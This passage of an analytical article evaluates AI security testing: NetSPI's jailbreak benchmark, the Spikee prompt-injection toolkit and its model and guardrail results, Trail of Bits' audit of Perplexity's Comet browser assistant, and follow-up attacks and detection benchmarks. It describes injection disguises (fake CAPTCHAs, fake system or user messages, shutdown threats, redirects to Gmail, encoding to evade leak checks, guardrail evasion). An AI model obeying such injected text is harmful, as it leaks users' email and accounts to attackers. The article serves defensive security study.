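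Some models have also become much more resistant to jailbreaks. NetSPI's system cost between $5 and $25 to run in 2024 and found 13 working prompts on average. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* set the harder task of finding universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one in every field tested. FAR.AI did not report how often the stronger safeguards block harmless requests, so its results don't show how they affect ordinary users.

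### What NetSPI opened up, and whether it kept the benchmark current

NetSPI called the paper a "living document" and promised regular updates, with later benchmarks for fairness and for changes in a model's performance over time. The regular updates seem never to have come. When checked in August 2025, the public repository that NetSPI (2024) created on 12 December 2024 had not changed since 16 December 2024 and had no open comments or corrections. NetSPI's *Kurtis Shelton*, a profile of one of the people behind the benchmark, lists the original announcement and the later webinar but no second edition.

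The benchmark is also less open than its name suggests. NetSPI offers the paper for download and invites readers to edit its text, but describes no attack code, prompts or trained scoring model in the repository. Another tester could build something similar from the usability questions, which were already public, and the published list of techniques and guardrail settings, but could not repeat NetSPI's test exactly. *JailbreakBench*, an academic benchmark from 2024, included a collection of attack prompts, 100 harmful behaviours to test for and a standard evaluation framework, partly because many earlier studies had withheld their prompts or code.

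NetSPI's newer benchmark, EchoBench, measures how well AI agents carry out penetration tests on web applications. A score of 100 means an agent matches the firm's early-career "associate" testers. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* argues that a score means little without such a reference point, and says the firm will publish the configuration and evaluation rules with every result. Breakability has no comparable reference point, because NetSPI did not measure how often a skilled person would break the same models in the same number of attempts.

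## Spikee: WithSecure and Reversec test applications for prompt injection

NetSPI's benchmark left out indirect prompt injection. In January 2025, the consulting arm of the Finnish security company WithSecure released Spikee, the Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation. It had spent the previous year testing clients' LLM applications for prompt injection. Capitella notes that, besides building chatbots, these clients used models to summarize text, tag resources and make decisions within automated workflows.

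Spikee soon changed owners when WithSecure sold its consulting business, which had about 250 employees, to the Swedish investment firm Neqst. WithSecure agreed to the sale on 23 January 2025 (WithSecure, *Inside information*, 2025) and completed it on 31 May (WithSecure, 2025). The business had relaunched as Reversec on 30 April (Salmon, *Reversec launches with offensive approach to cybersecurity*, 2025). Capitella, Spikee's lead developer, now works for Reversec, which still updates the tool.

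Spikee's original attacks had the same goals as ordinary web attacks: stealing data, running an attacker's script in another user's browser (cross-site scripting), or exhausting resources by making the model write very long answers. Capitella wanted to measure how easily an attacker could compromise a system, since a client learns little from a plain yes or no.

### How Spikee runs a test

Spikee first generates a dataset of attacks and then sends each entry to the target.

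1. The tester prepares three lists: harmless documents of the kind the application reads, instructions that an attacker might want the model to follow, and jailbreak wrappers, which are phrasings meant to make the model obey. A wrapper might claim, for example, that developers are testing the system.
2. Spikee puts each instruction into each wrapper and inserts the result into each document. The tester chooses where in the document it goes and which characters separate it from the surrounding text. Plugins can add disguised copies, for instance with digits in place of letters or with characters that are invisible on screen.
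3. A target module, which is a short Python program, passes each entry to the application and returns the response.
4. A judge decides whether the attack worked. For security attacks, it usually searches the response for a canary.
5. If an entry fails, Spikee can launch a dynamic attack, which keeps changing the entry until it succeeds or reaches a limit, by default 1,000 versions.

The lists multiply quickly. The dataset for Spikee's first model benchmark has 1,912 entries, and the breakdown that Capitella published fits this calculation:

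(34 wrappers × 7 instructions × 2 tasks × 4 prompt set-ups) + 8 ready-made entries = 1,912

The benchmark therefore contains far fewer than 1,912 different attacks. If a model has learned to ignore one wrapper, 56 entries may fail together.

When testing an application, Spikee supplies only the part an attacker could control, such as an email, and the application adds its own instructions. When testing a bare model, Spikee has to supply the whole prompt, including a task such as summarizing the document. The same attack can therefore give different results against a model and against an application built on it.

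Every application needs its own target module, and Reversec says writing one is typically the first step of an engagement. Testers can avoid writing one by exporting the dataset to Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and replaying web requests. The tester captures one request for a summary and replaces an email in it with a placeholder, and Burp then inserts each hostile email in turn. Capitella advises agreeing on the rate of requests with the client first, and sending one request at a time if in doubt.

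Connecting the tool to the application can be difficult. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) describes the same problem recurring across engagements at the consultancy TrustedSec. The tester has to keep a login session alive, replace expired access tokens and format each message correctly. Otherwise the attacks may never reach the part of the system being tested, and if nobody notices, the application looks secure because every attack has failed.

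Searching for a canary takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it could raise a false alarm if the model quotes the attacker's text to warn the user about it. Applications that call a model several times in sequence are particularly hard to test. One call may rewrite the user's question, a second may answer it, and a third may put the answer into a fixed format. Capitella explains in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* that these steps can obscure whether an attack worked, and that an attacker can write an injection that survives the early steps and takes effect later.

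Spikee uses LLM judges to assess whether an attack achieved a goal such as getting a chatbot to give investment advice. Some engagements take place on networks where the tester cannot call an outside model, so Reversec provides an offline option for recording the responses and judging them later.

### Fixed, dynamic and adaptive attacks

Version 0.1 of Spikee sent a fixed list of prompts, and version 0.2 added dynamic attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals until a variant of the prompt works. It doesn't use the target's answers to choose its next attempt. Capitella therefore warned that the dynamic attacks in version 0.2 might not match the adaptive attacks in academic research, which adjust to a particular target's weaknesses.

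The current documentation lists attacks that adapt to the target's replies. In Crescendo, a second LLM opens with harmless messages and gradually escalates, referring back to what the target has said. GOAT gives an attacking LLM a range of jailbreak techniques to use during a conversation. These attacks work best against a chatbot, because someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger usually can't see the LLM's summary of it and so has much less to adapt to.

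A dynamic attack changes the meaning of the success rate from the share of prompts that work on the first try to the share for which some version works within the limit, which may be 1,000 tries. A client comparing scores from before and after a fix needs to know that the tester used the same setting both times.

### What sixty emails can prove

Capitella's webmail demonstration used 60 hostile emails, which combined each of 30 wrappers with two delimiters. Nineteen emails worked (31.67%), 12 with the injected text on its own line and 7 with it in parentheses.

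That gap is weak evidence that the delimiter matters. If the 19 successes fell at random into two groups of 30, a gap of five or more would still appear about 27% of the time. A better test would count only the wrappers that worked with one delimiter and failed with the other. Capitella does not give results for each wrapper, but the result most favorable to the separate line would be five wrappers that worked only there and none that worked only in parentheses. Five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in 16, so even that result would not meet the usual significance threshold of one in 20.

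The choice of wrappers probably mattered more. Capitella sorted them into 15 families, and seven of these never worked, including the well-known "DAN" persona, which tells the model that it has no restrictions. Those seven families made up 24 of the emails. Of the other 36 emails, 19 worked (53%). The same application could have scored 0% or 53%, depending on which wrappers were selected. However, each family has too few emails for its own success rate to be reliable. The only family with a 100% success rate consists of one wrapper, which worked with both delimiters.

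Capitella suggests two uses for such results. A client's managers can see from the successful emails what an attacker could do, and one success is enough for that. The client can also use the success rate as a baseline for measuring a repair, because the list of attacks stays the same. Neither use requires 31.67% to be the application's "true" vulnerability, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

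### The first model benchmark

WithSecure also ran Spikee against 19 models released between late 2023 and early 2025, using a dataset from December 2024. It tested each model with four prompt set-ups: a bare prompt containing only the task and the document, one with spotlighting (markers around the document to help the model distinguish data from instructions), one with a system message instead, and one with both. This selection from Capitella shows the attack success rate in each set-up, where lower is better.

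| Model | Bare prompt | Spotlighting | System message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 47% | 41% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 69% | 48% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 77% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 83% | 83% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 85% | 82% | 55% |
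| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 88% | 89% | 91% |

All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time and removes most of the randomness between runs. The results still depend on the choice of attacks, and a different set of 34 wrappers might have reversed the order of closely matched models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Spotlighting alone raised the attack success rate for 15 of the 19 models and the average from 51% to 56%. A system message alone left the average almost unchanged at 50%, but the two together lowered it to 39%. The markers may do little unless the model is told what they are for. The results for o1-mini fit this explanation, since neither measure helped on its own but both together stopped every attack. o1-mini did not accept system messages, so the testers put the text at the start of the prompt instead.

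Developers would have needed to test this defence on their chosen model before relying on it. It did not help Llama 3.3 70B, and it made the smaller Llama 3.1 8B slightly more vulnerable. Attack success also varied by task. With both measures in place, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 60% of the time when it was summarizing a document and 19% when it was answering a question about one.

These percentages don't measure damage directly. Three of the seven instructions are harmless requests to encode or translate something, which test whether the model will follow an instruction in a document at all. A model that translates on command might still refuse to insert a script, and an application might remove the script before it reaches a user's browser.

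The scores are now out of date. In mid-2025, Capitella said that updated benchmarks were planned, and Reversec has since released a new security dataset, dated January 2026, but it does not seem to have published any model scores with it. Spikee began as an alternative to generic jailbreak testing, but its newer collections go beyond that purpose. Reversec wrote one that tests whether a chatbot can be persuaded to give financial advice, and borrowed others, including about 1,400 generic jailbreaks that people had posted on sites such as Discord and Reddit.

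### Guardrails and thirty harmless documents

WithSecure tested guardrails separately, with 238 attacks and 30 harmless documents. The number of attacks matches the 34 wrappers multiplied by seven instructions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Capitella published.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected, of 238 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 238 | 1 |
| Azure Prompt Shields, for documents | 217 | 4 |
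| Bedrock Guardrails, high setting | 209 | 1 |
| Meta PromptGuard, injection label | 180 | 10 |
| Meta PromptGuard, jailbreak label | 105 | 3 |

The test used only 30 harmless documents, so each false alarm adds 3.33 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 17%, and four with a rate of about 4% to 31%, so the test cannot show that Azure's guardrail blocks more harmless text than Amazon's. It does show large differences in detection, at least for this list of attacks.

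Capitella also published each guardrail's accuracy, the share of all 268 items that it classified correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 89% of the items were attacks. A filter that blocked every document would have scored 88.81%, the same as Bedrock Guardrails and much higher than either version of PromptGuard.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, has the same problem. Bedrock Guardrails had a precision of 99.52% in the test. But if a company processed 100,000 documents and 100 of them contained an attack, then at the measured rates the guardrail would catch about 88 attacks and raise about 3,330 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate in that situation, and it is the test's least precise measurement because it is based on only 30 documents.

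Amazon's guardrail did much better on harmless text in WithSecure's test than in NetSPI's, where switching it on halved the number of correct answers. NetSPI wrapped its exam questions in detailed instructions, while WithSecure sent documents. This fits the suspicion that the wording of NetSPI's prompts triggered the detector, although NetSPI also ran a content filter and used a different strength setting.

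The attacks in WithSecure's test were undisguised, which favours the guardrails. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch et al., 2025) tested six guardrails, including Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard, against disguised attacks. The researchers, several of them from the AI security company Mindgard, used two kinds of disguise. One alters individual characters so that the guardrail no longer recognises the text but a language model can still understand it. The other uses an algorithm to find the words that most influence the guardrail's decision, then changes them. Both evaded detection while preserving the attack, in some cases every time.

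An attacker who cannot inspect a company's guardrail can still use the second method. Hackett and colleagues used an open model to work out which words mattered, then used the results to improve their attacks on closed guardrails. Zou's team similarly transferred GCG suffixes from open models to closed ones. A guardrail is in one respect an easier target than the model behind it, because the attacker only has to change one classification from "attack" to "harmless". The disguised text then has to work on the model too.

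InjecGuard's perfect score calls for caution because the attacks followed known patterns, and a guardrail may have learned similar ones in training. To address this, Reversec's current collection includes a set of jailbreaks chosen to avoid overlap with the training data of common safety classifiers. Several Spikee plugins also disguise attacks by altering characters, so a tester can now try a guardrail against both plain and disguised versions.

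### Why a low success rate is not security

Capitella's warning about low success rates is based on published adaptive attacks, which had reached success rates of nearly 100% against leading models under various conditions. Capitella therefore told clients to assume that an attacker with enough time and access would succeed.

Later results show how much persistence can matter. In a Gray Swan test, a single strong injection worked against Claude Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, these rates would have been 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that injections almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Testers therefore have to measure the risk from repeated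 attempts directly, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

The choice of attacks matters even when the model and the testing company stay the same. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports a success rate of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, about a ninth of the 4.7% above. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user, and the attempts presumably included many poor ones.

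A tester can also ask the wrong kind of question many times. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a customer's support assistant that the consultancy Quarkslab attacked in a red-team exercise. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, so a fixed list of such questions would have produced a success rate of zero. When El Yadini asked for the answer as structured data instead of prose, the assistant disclosed its tool calls, details of internal documents and the output of its safety classifier, but never its system prompt. The first leak came after 130 refusals.

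Newer models resist injection much better than those in WithSecure's benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. He was discussing a case in which 6,000 attempts had all failed. That result suggests a success rate below about 0.05% for attempts of the same kind, but it is very weak evidence about how often cleverer attacks would succeed.

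Capitella mainly advises clients to limit the number of attempts. An application can count the suspicious messages from each user and suspend the account after a set number, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. This suits a chatbot whose users have to log in. It would protect the webmail application less well, because the attacker can send each email from a new address and the account belongs to the victim.

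Other controls limit what a successful injection can do. In the webmail case, the application could refuse to display images from unknown servers. The reset code would then stay in the summary even if the model followed the attacker's instructions. Capitella also recommends that a person approve important actions and that the application check the model's output for unexpected links or code.

Other consultancies have reached similar conclusions. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) reports that NCC Group's team examined dozens of AI applications and found many developers treating guardrails as a primary security control. Brauchler calls eliminating prompt injection a lost cause and prefers to design the application so that injected text cannot reach anything valuable. In *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once*, Capitella (2026) likewise expects prompt-based guardrails to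 fail against determined attackers and recommends testing how data moves through the whole application.

The best recent results also depend on the application. Opus 5 resisted every attack in one set of browser tests, but The Decoder points out that this holds only in products with Auto Mode switched on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions. Testing these safeguards requires running the attacks through the product rather than against the model alone.

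### Two firms, two rankings

Spikee and NetSPI's benchmark appeared within about two months of each other and cover six of the same models. The table compares Spikee's bare-prompt results with NetSPI's breakability scores from its first round, without guardrails. Lower is better in both.

| Model | Spikee success rate | Spikee rank | NetSPI breakability | NetSPI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
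| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 2 | 8.95 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 3 | 1.89 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 4 | 8.17 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 5 | 5.61 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 6 | 4.47 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models:

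1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 28) / (6 × 35) = 0.2

Two random orders of six models would agree at least this well more than a third of the time. The slight agreement comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks first in both tests. The correlation for the other five models is −0.4. Six models are too few to prove that the two tests are unrelated in general, but a client choosing between these models would have received conflicting rankings.

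Chance could explain some of the differences, because Spikee's results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are close, as are NetSPI's scores for GPT-4o and Mixtral. Chance is much less likely to explain the reversal of Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. In Spikee's test, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded almost four times as often as attacks on Mixtral, but NetSPI found Mixtral twice as breakable as GPT-4o mini. NetSPI divided successes by failures and WithSecure divided them by all attempts, but this does not explain the reversal because both formulas rank the same results in the same order.

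The most important difference is probably the task. NetSPI tried to get harmful content out of each model, so a model thoroughly trained to refuse would do well. Spikee uses instructions such as translating text or producing an image link, which developers have little reason to train a model to refuse. To resist them, the model must notice that they came from a document and not from the user.

A weak model may also pass Spikee's test because it overlooks the hidden instruction or makes an encoding mistake. The canary then doesn't appear, and the attack counts as a failure. This could explain how Mixtral, an older model, came second in Spikee's ranking and last in NetSPI's. But size alone does not explain the pattern, since the larger Llama 3.1 model was more vulnerable than the smaller one in Spikee's test, while GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o mini.

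NetSPI's attacker also had up to five attempts per technique and could use feedback to rewrite a failed prompt, while Spikee's benchmark sent each fixed prompt once. Some models may resist a first attempt well but fail under repeated attempts. Cisco found evidence of this in 2026, when the same group of models ranked differently on single messages than on longer conversations.

The judges made different kinds of mistakes. Spikee's canary search would miss an attack that worked in an unexpected way, and NetSPI's evaluator model could mistake a safe answer for a harmful one. A few such mistakes could change NetSPI's ranking of models that rarely break. The firms also ran some models on different services. WithSecure used Together AI for the open models, and NetSPI used Amazon's Bedrock.

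Spikee's results show that the prompt set-up can also change a ranking. With spotlighting and a system message, Llama 3.1 8B falls from third to last among the six models, and the correlation with NetSPI's ranking drops from 0.2 to −0.14. The two benchmarks differ in task, attempts, judge and set-up, and it is impossible to tell from the published scores how much each contributed to the difference in rankings. A tester could measure each effect by changing one factor at a time, and the current version of Spikee has most of the features needed, including harmful requests, LLM judges and attacks that rewrite a failed prompt.

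## The Comet audit: Trail of Bits publishes what it found for Perplexity

Consultancies rarely publish what they find in a named client's product, but Trail of Bits did so for Perplexity, an AI search company that hired the firm to test its Comet web browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published on 20 February 2026, describes four prompt injection techniques and five exploits that used them to steal a user's email.

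Comet has an AI assistant in a sidebar that can read the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. The consultants' video of one exploit dates from April 2025. Comet launched on 9 July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity's Comet AI Browser* (2025). The public learned of the exploits ten months after the test and seven months after the launch. By then, other researchers had published similar attacks on the same assistant.

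### Two trust zones and the paths between them

Trail of Bits began with a threat model, which maps the parts of a system, who can be trusted in each and how data moves between them. It divided Comet into two main trust zones. The user's computer holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers hold the chat and the assistant's working sessions.

The assistant's tools connect the two zones. They can fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search the browsing history. These tools are dangerous because cookies keep the user logged in, so if the assistant opens Gmail, it can read the user's inbox.

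The consultants used this map to look for a way that an attacker's page could make the assistant collect private data and send it to the attacker. All five exploits did this. The user opened a page that the attacker controlled and asked for a summary, and the assistant sent the contents of the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server.

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops an ordinary malicious page from reading another site's content. An assistant that can read any page the user can read gives an attacker a way around this policy. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that a successful injection could still bypass the policy in the least restrictive cases.

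### Four ways to disguise an instruction

Trail of Bits sorted its techniques by how the attacker disguises the instruction:

- **Summarization instructions** exploit the task itself. The user has asked for a summary, and the page includes directions for producing one, which the assistant often followed.
- **Fake security checks** present the instruction as a safety measure, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) or a content validator.
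- **Fake system instructions** imitate the formatting that might mark an order from the assistant's developer.
- **Fake user requests** imitate a message from the user.

Summarization instructions and fake security checks give the assistant a reason to comply, while fake system instructions and fake user requests misrepresent who wrote the text. Three of the five exploits combined two of these techniques.

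| Exploit | Disguise | How it obtained the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security check | The assistant had to copy text from a supposed abuse-detection page, which redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments | Summarization instructions | The assistant had to assemble an article from three parts, one of which redirected to Gmail |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarization instructions, fake system instructions | The same assembly task, with a warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance |
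| Security validator | Fake security check, fake system instructions | The assistant had to submit the page and a notice for approval, and the notice redirected to Gmail |
| User impersonation | Fake user request, summarization instructions | A fake message authorised the assistant to share personal data with a second page, whose instructions led it to Gmail |

In the fragments exploit, the attacker got the user's emails without asking the assistant for them. The assistant tried to fetch part of an article from the attacker's site, which redirected it to Gmail, and the inbox opened because the user was logged in. The assistant treated the inbox as the missing part of the article and put its text in the web address of the next page it opened, which belonged to the attacker.

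Capitella's webmail attack also sent data out in a web address, but it could steal only what the application had already given the model, whereas Comet's assistant could fetch more.

In the user impersonation exploit, the first page granted a false permission and the second page relied on it. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain greater access.

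Trail of Bits published no success rates. It describes the assistant as "often" following summarization instructions and as "more likely" to follow an instruction that looks like a security measure, so readers can't tell which disguise worked best or how reliable any of them was.

### The exploit that needed its typos

The threatening version of the fragments exploit contained three words that the consultants had accidentally misspelled in their first draft. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the typos to work.

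It offers no explanation and does not report how many times each version was tried. The corrected warning may have looked more like attacks that the model had learned to reject, but that is a guess. Chance could also explain the difference. If both versions worked half the time, a tester who tried each once would have a one in four chance of seeing the misspelled version succeed and the corrected one fail. Even 20 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. The assistant identified the warning as a fake, which is better evidence than a bare failure, but "necessary" is still a strong word for an effect with no published count.

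If the effect is real, small changes to an attack can invalidate a test. An exploit may stop working if a consultant corrects its spelling for the report. A client who retypes the attack after a fix may see it fail and wrongly credit the fix. Repeating such a test requires the exact text, the model version and the number of attempts. The public account of the Comet audit does not identify the model, and outsiders cannot restore the April 2025 version of the assistant because Perplexity controls the service.

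*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* illustrates how hard it is to reproduce older attacks. Recent papers on agents that operate computers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly against models since retired. When the researchers rebuilt the techniques as handwritten templates and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded. The newer models may be more resistant, but the templates may also have lost, as the corrected warning did, some detail that made the originals work.

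### "Before launch"

Trail of Bits' account quotes Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, as saying that the consultancy's approach "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". Perplexity also assured businesses that the security features they needed were "already built into the core of Comet", as quoted in Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*.

Brave and LayerX soon reported ways to hijack the assistant. Brave makes a rival browser and was developing an assistant with similar abilities. LayerX sells browser security and had announced support for Comet in July 2025.

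| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits demonstrates an exploit during the audit |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet launches |
| 25 July 2025 | Brave reports an injection flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix, which Brave finds incomplete the next day |
| 13 August 2025 | Brave's final test before publication suggests that the flaw is fixed |
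| 20 August 2025 | Brave publishes its findings |
| 27 August 2025 | LayerX reports a different attack to Perplexity |
| Early October 2025 | LayerX's findings become public |
| 25 November 2025 | Researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University release BrowseSafe |
| 20 February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the audit |
| October 2026 | BrowseSafe++ appears |

Brave's attack, like the exploits from the audit, began when the user asked Comet to summarize a page. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a malicious Reddit comment hidden behind a spoiler tag. The comment made the assistant look up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, request a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and post both the address and the code as a reply. The attacker could then use them to take over the account. This attack was easier to deliver than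 the five from the audit because the attacker only had to post on the website, not control it.

Brave's finding is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Polley's statement. Chaikin and Sahib say Brave's attack worked because Comet passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Trail of Bits likewise says its exploits worked because the assistant did not treat outside content as untrusted. If Perplexity had fully repaired that weakness before launch, Brave's attack should not have worked sixteen days later. Perplexity may have blocked the five exploits without fixing the underlying weakness, or a later change may have brought it back. Trail of Bits published no retest, so its account does not show which explanation is right.

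Perplexity's head of communications said that the flaw Brave reported "is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave later added a note to its article saying that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully prevented this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

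LayerX found an attack that hid the instruction in a link, so a filter that examined only web pages would have missed it. A link can open a conversation with Perplexity's assistant and include the user's question in its web address. LayerX wrote a malicious request into such a link and set a parameter that made the assistant consult its memory of the user's activity instead of searching the web. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past it by telling the assistant to encode the data first. In LayerX's demonstrations, one click was enough to steal emails or calendar invitations.

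Perplexity told LayerX that it saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Valasys Media, a secondary source, says that Perplexity later confirmed the problem but said it had found and patched it independently.

Perplexity's responses to other unsolicited reports were also mixed. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and Perplexity raised its assessment of the flaw after ActiveFence's initial disclosure. The security company SquareX demonstrated an attack using a malicious browser extension. SecurityWeek reported that Perplexity dismissed this as "fake security research" because a person would have to be tricked into installing the malware by hand. Perplexity still took some measures against the method.

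These public reports had consequences while the audit remained private. On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter over Comet's access to its store and cited press coverage of LayerX's attack as evidence of the risk. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, mentions Brave's finding but lists "None found" under third-party testing and audits of Comet. Someone comparing browsers on public evidence could have concluded that Perplexity had never hired outside testers.

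### What the consultants recommended

Trail of Bits ended its account with five recommendations for companies that build AI products. It advised them to map trust boundaries before deployment, to keep system instructions, user input and outside content separate, and to test regularly with a library of injection techniques. It also advised them to give an agent only the permissions it needs, and to check and monitor the agent's input as they would any other untrusted input.

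Limiting permissions would have been the most direct defence against these exploits. An assistant that could not open Gmail while summarizing a page would have had no emails to leak, whatever disguise the attacker used. Chaikin and Sahib make the same point when they ask whether a browser needs access to a user's email just to summarize a Reddit discussion. They also want the browser to check each proposed action against the user's request, and to ask the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email. Confirmation would stop an attack only if it covered every way data could leave, including opening a web address, which the fragments exploit did instead of sending an email.

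### Did the audit feed BrowseSafe?

Trail of Bits refers readers to a Perplexity blog post and research paper for details of how the company addressed the findings. Its description of the paper closely matches the title of *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). *BrowseSafe*, which Polley co-wrote, presents a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages and a system for blocking them.

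However, the November 2025 version of the paper does not mention Trail of Bits or the audit in its text, references or acknowledgements. According to the paper, the page structures came from 100,000 anonymised outputs of a browser agent with millions of users, and the researchers generated the injections themselves. They cite earlier academic work for the attack types they used.

Some of those types resemble the audit's techniques. "Delimiter injection", for instance, imitates the markers that separate parts of a model's input, much as fake system instructions do, but this idea was already in the academic literature. None of the eleven types is a fake security check, which Trail of Bits used in two of its five exploits. That type would probably appear if Perplexity had turned the audit into test cases. Its absence is weak evidence against direct reuse, since the benchmark may have put such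 attacks under a broader heading.

The BrowseSafe-Bench benchmark has 14,719 pages. Pages with and without attacks both include distractors, innocent features that resemble an attack, such as hidden form fields. Without distractors, a detector could do well just by flagging complicated pages. Average accuracy across the models Zhang and colleagues tested fell from about 90% on pages with no distractors to 81% on pages with three.

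Perplexity's own detector scans the raw content that a tool returns. If it finds an injection, the system replaces that content with a notice telling the assistant what happened. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported the company's claim of a 91% detection rate. The figure seems to come from one of the paper's combined scores and not from the share of attacks that the detector caught. One such score is F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of attacks detected):

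F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841) = 0.904

The detection rate in the ordinary sense is the recall, 84.1%. About one attack in six therefore got through, not one in ten.

The detector also performed worse on attacks unlike those in its training data. Its F1 score fell to 0.863 when the researchers left some attack types out of training, and to 0.788 when they left out injections in some parts of a page. Testers from the security company Lasso soon got past it with standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

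### BrowseSafe++ and injections from real websites

The successor benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces most of the generated attacks with real ones. It provides 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from production websites and 6,488 keep injections from BrowseSafe. Each pair consists of an attacked page and a copy without the injection, so a detector cannot succeed by learning that attacked pages tend to cover different topics.

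The researchers started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged some of them, and others matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three models judge each page twice and kept the page if at least four of the six judgments identified an injection. 5.3% of the pages passed. They then rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy but left the injection unchanged. The collection is more realistic than its predecessor, but it cannot include attacks that both the classifier and the text patterns missed.

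Chen and colleagues added fake verification requests and fake policy updates to the list of attack types because they had often seen them on production websites. Trail of Bits' validator exploit had combined the two, so real attackers use disguises much like the consultants'. BrowseSafe++ has 788 pairs with fake verification requests and 197 with fake policy updates. Polley is again a co-author, but this paper does not mention the audit either.

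There is therefore no documented link between the audit and the contents of either benchmark. Polley said that Perplexity's continuing security tests now draw on Trail of Bits' threat-modeling framework, but Perplexity could use the framework internally without adding any of the exploits to a public dataset.

BrowseSafe++ also tests whether models resist the injections they can recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate test.

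The researchers also measured how much rewording helps an attacker, which is relevant to the typo problem. They tested injections from the benchmark on seven models, using 1,024 tasks. The original wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection in response to the model's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

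Extra attempts alone would also have raised the success rate, but they can't explain all of the increase. Kimi K2, an open model from China, followed the original injection on 0.59% of tasks. If attempts were independent, sending the same text 64 times would be expected to succeed on no more than about 32% of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.0059)^64 ≈ 0.32

The actual figure was 95%, so the revisions must have made most of the difference.

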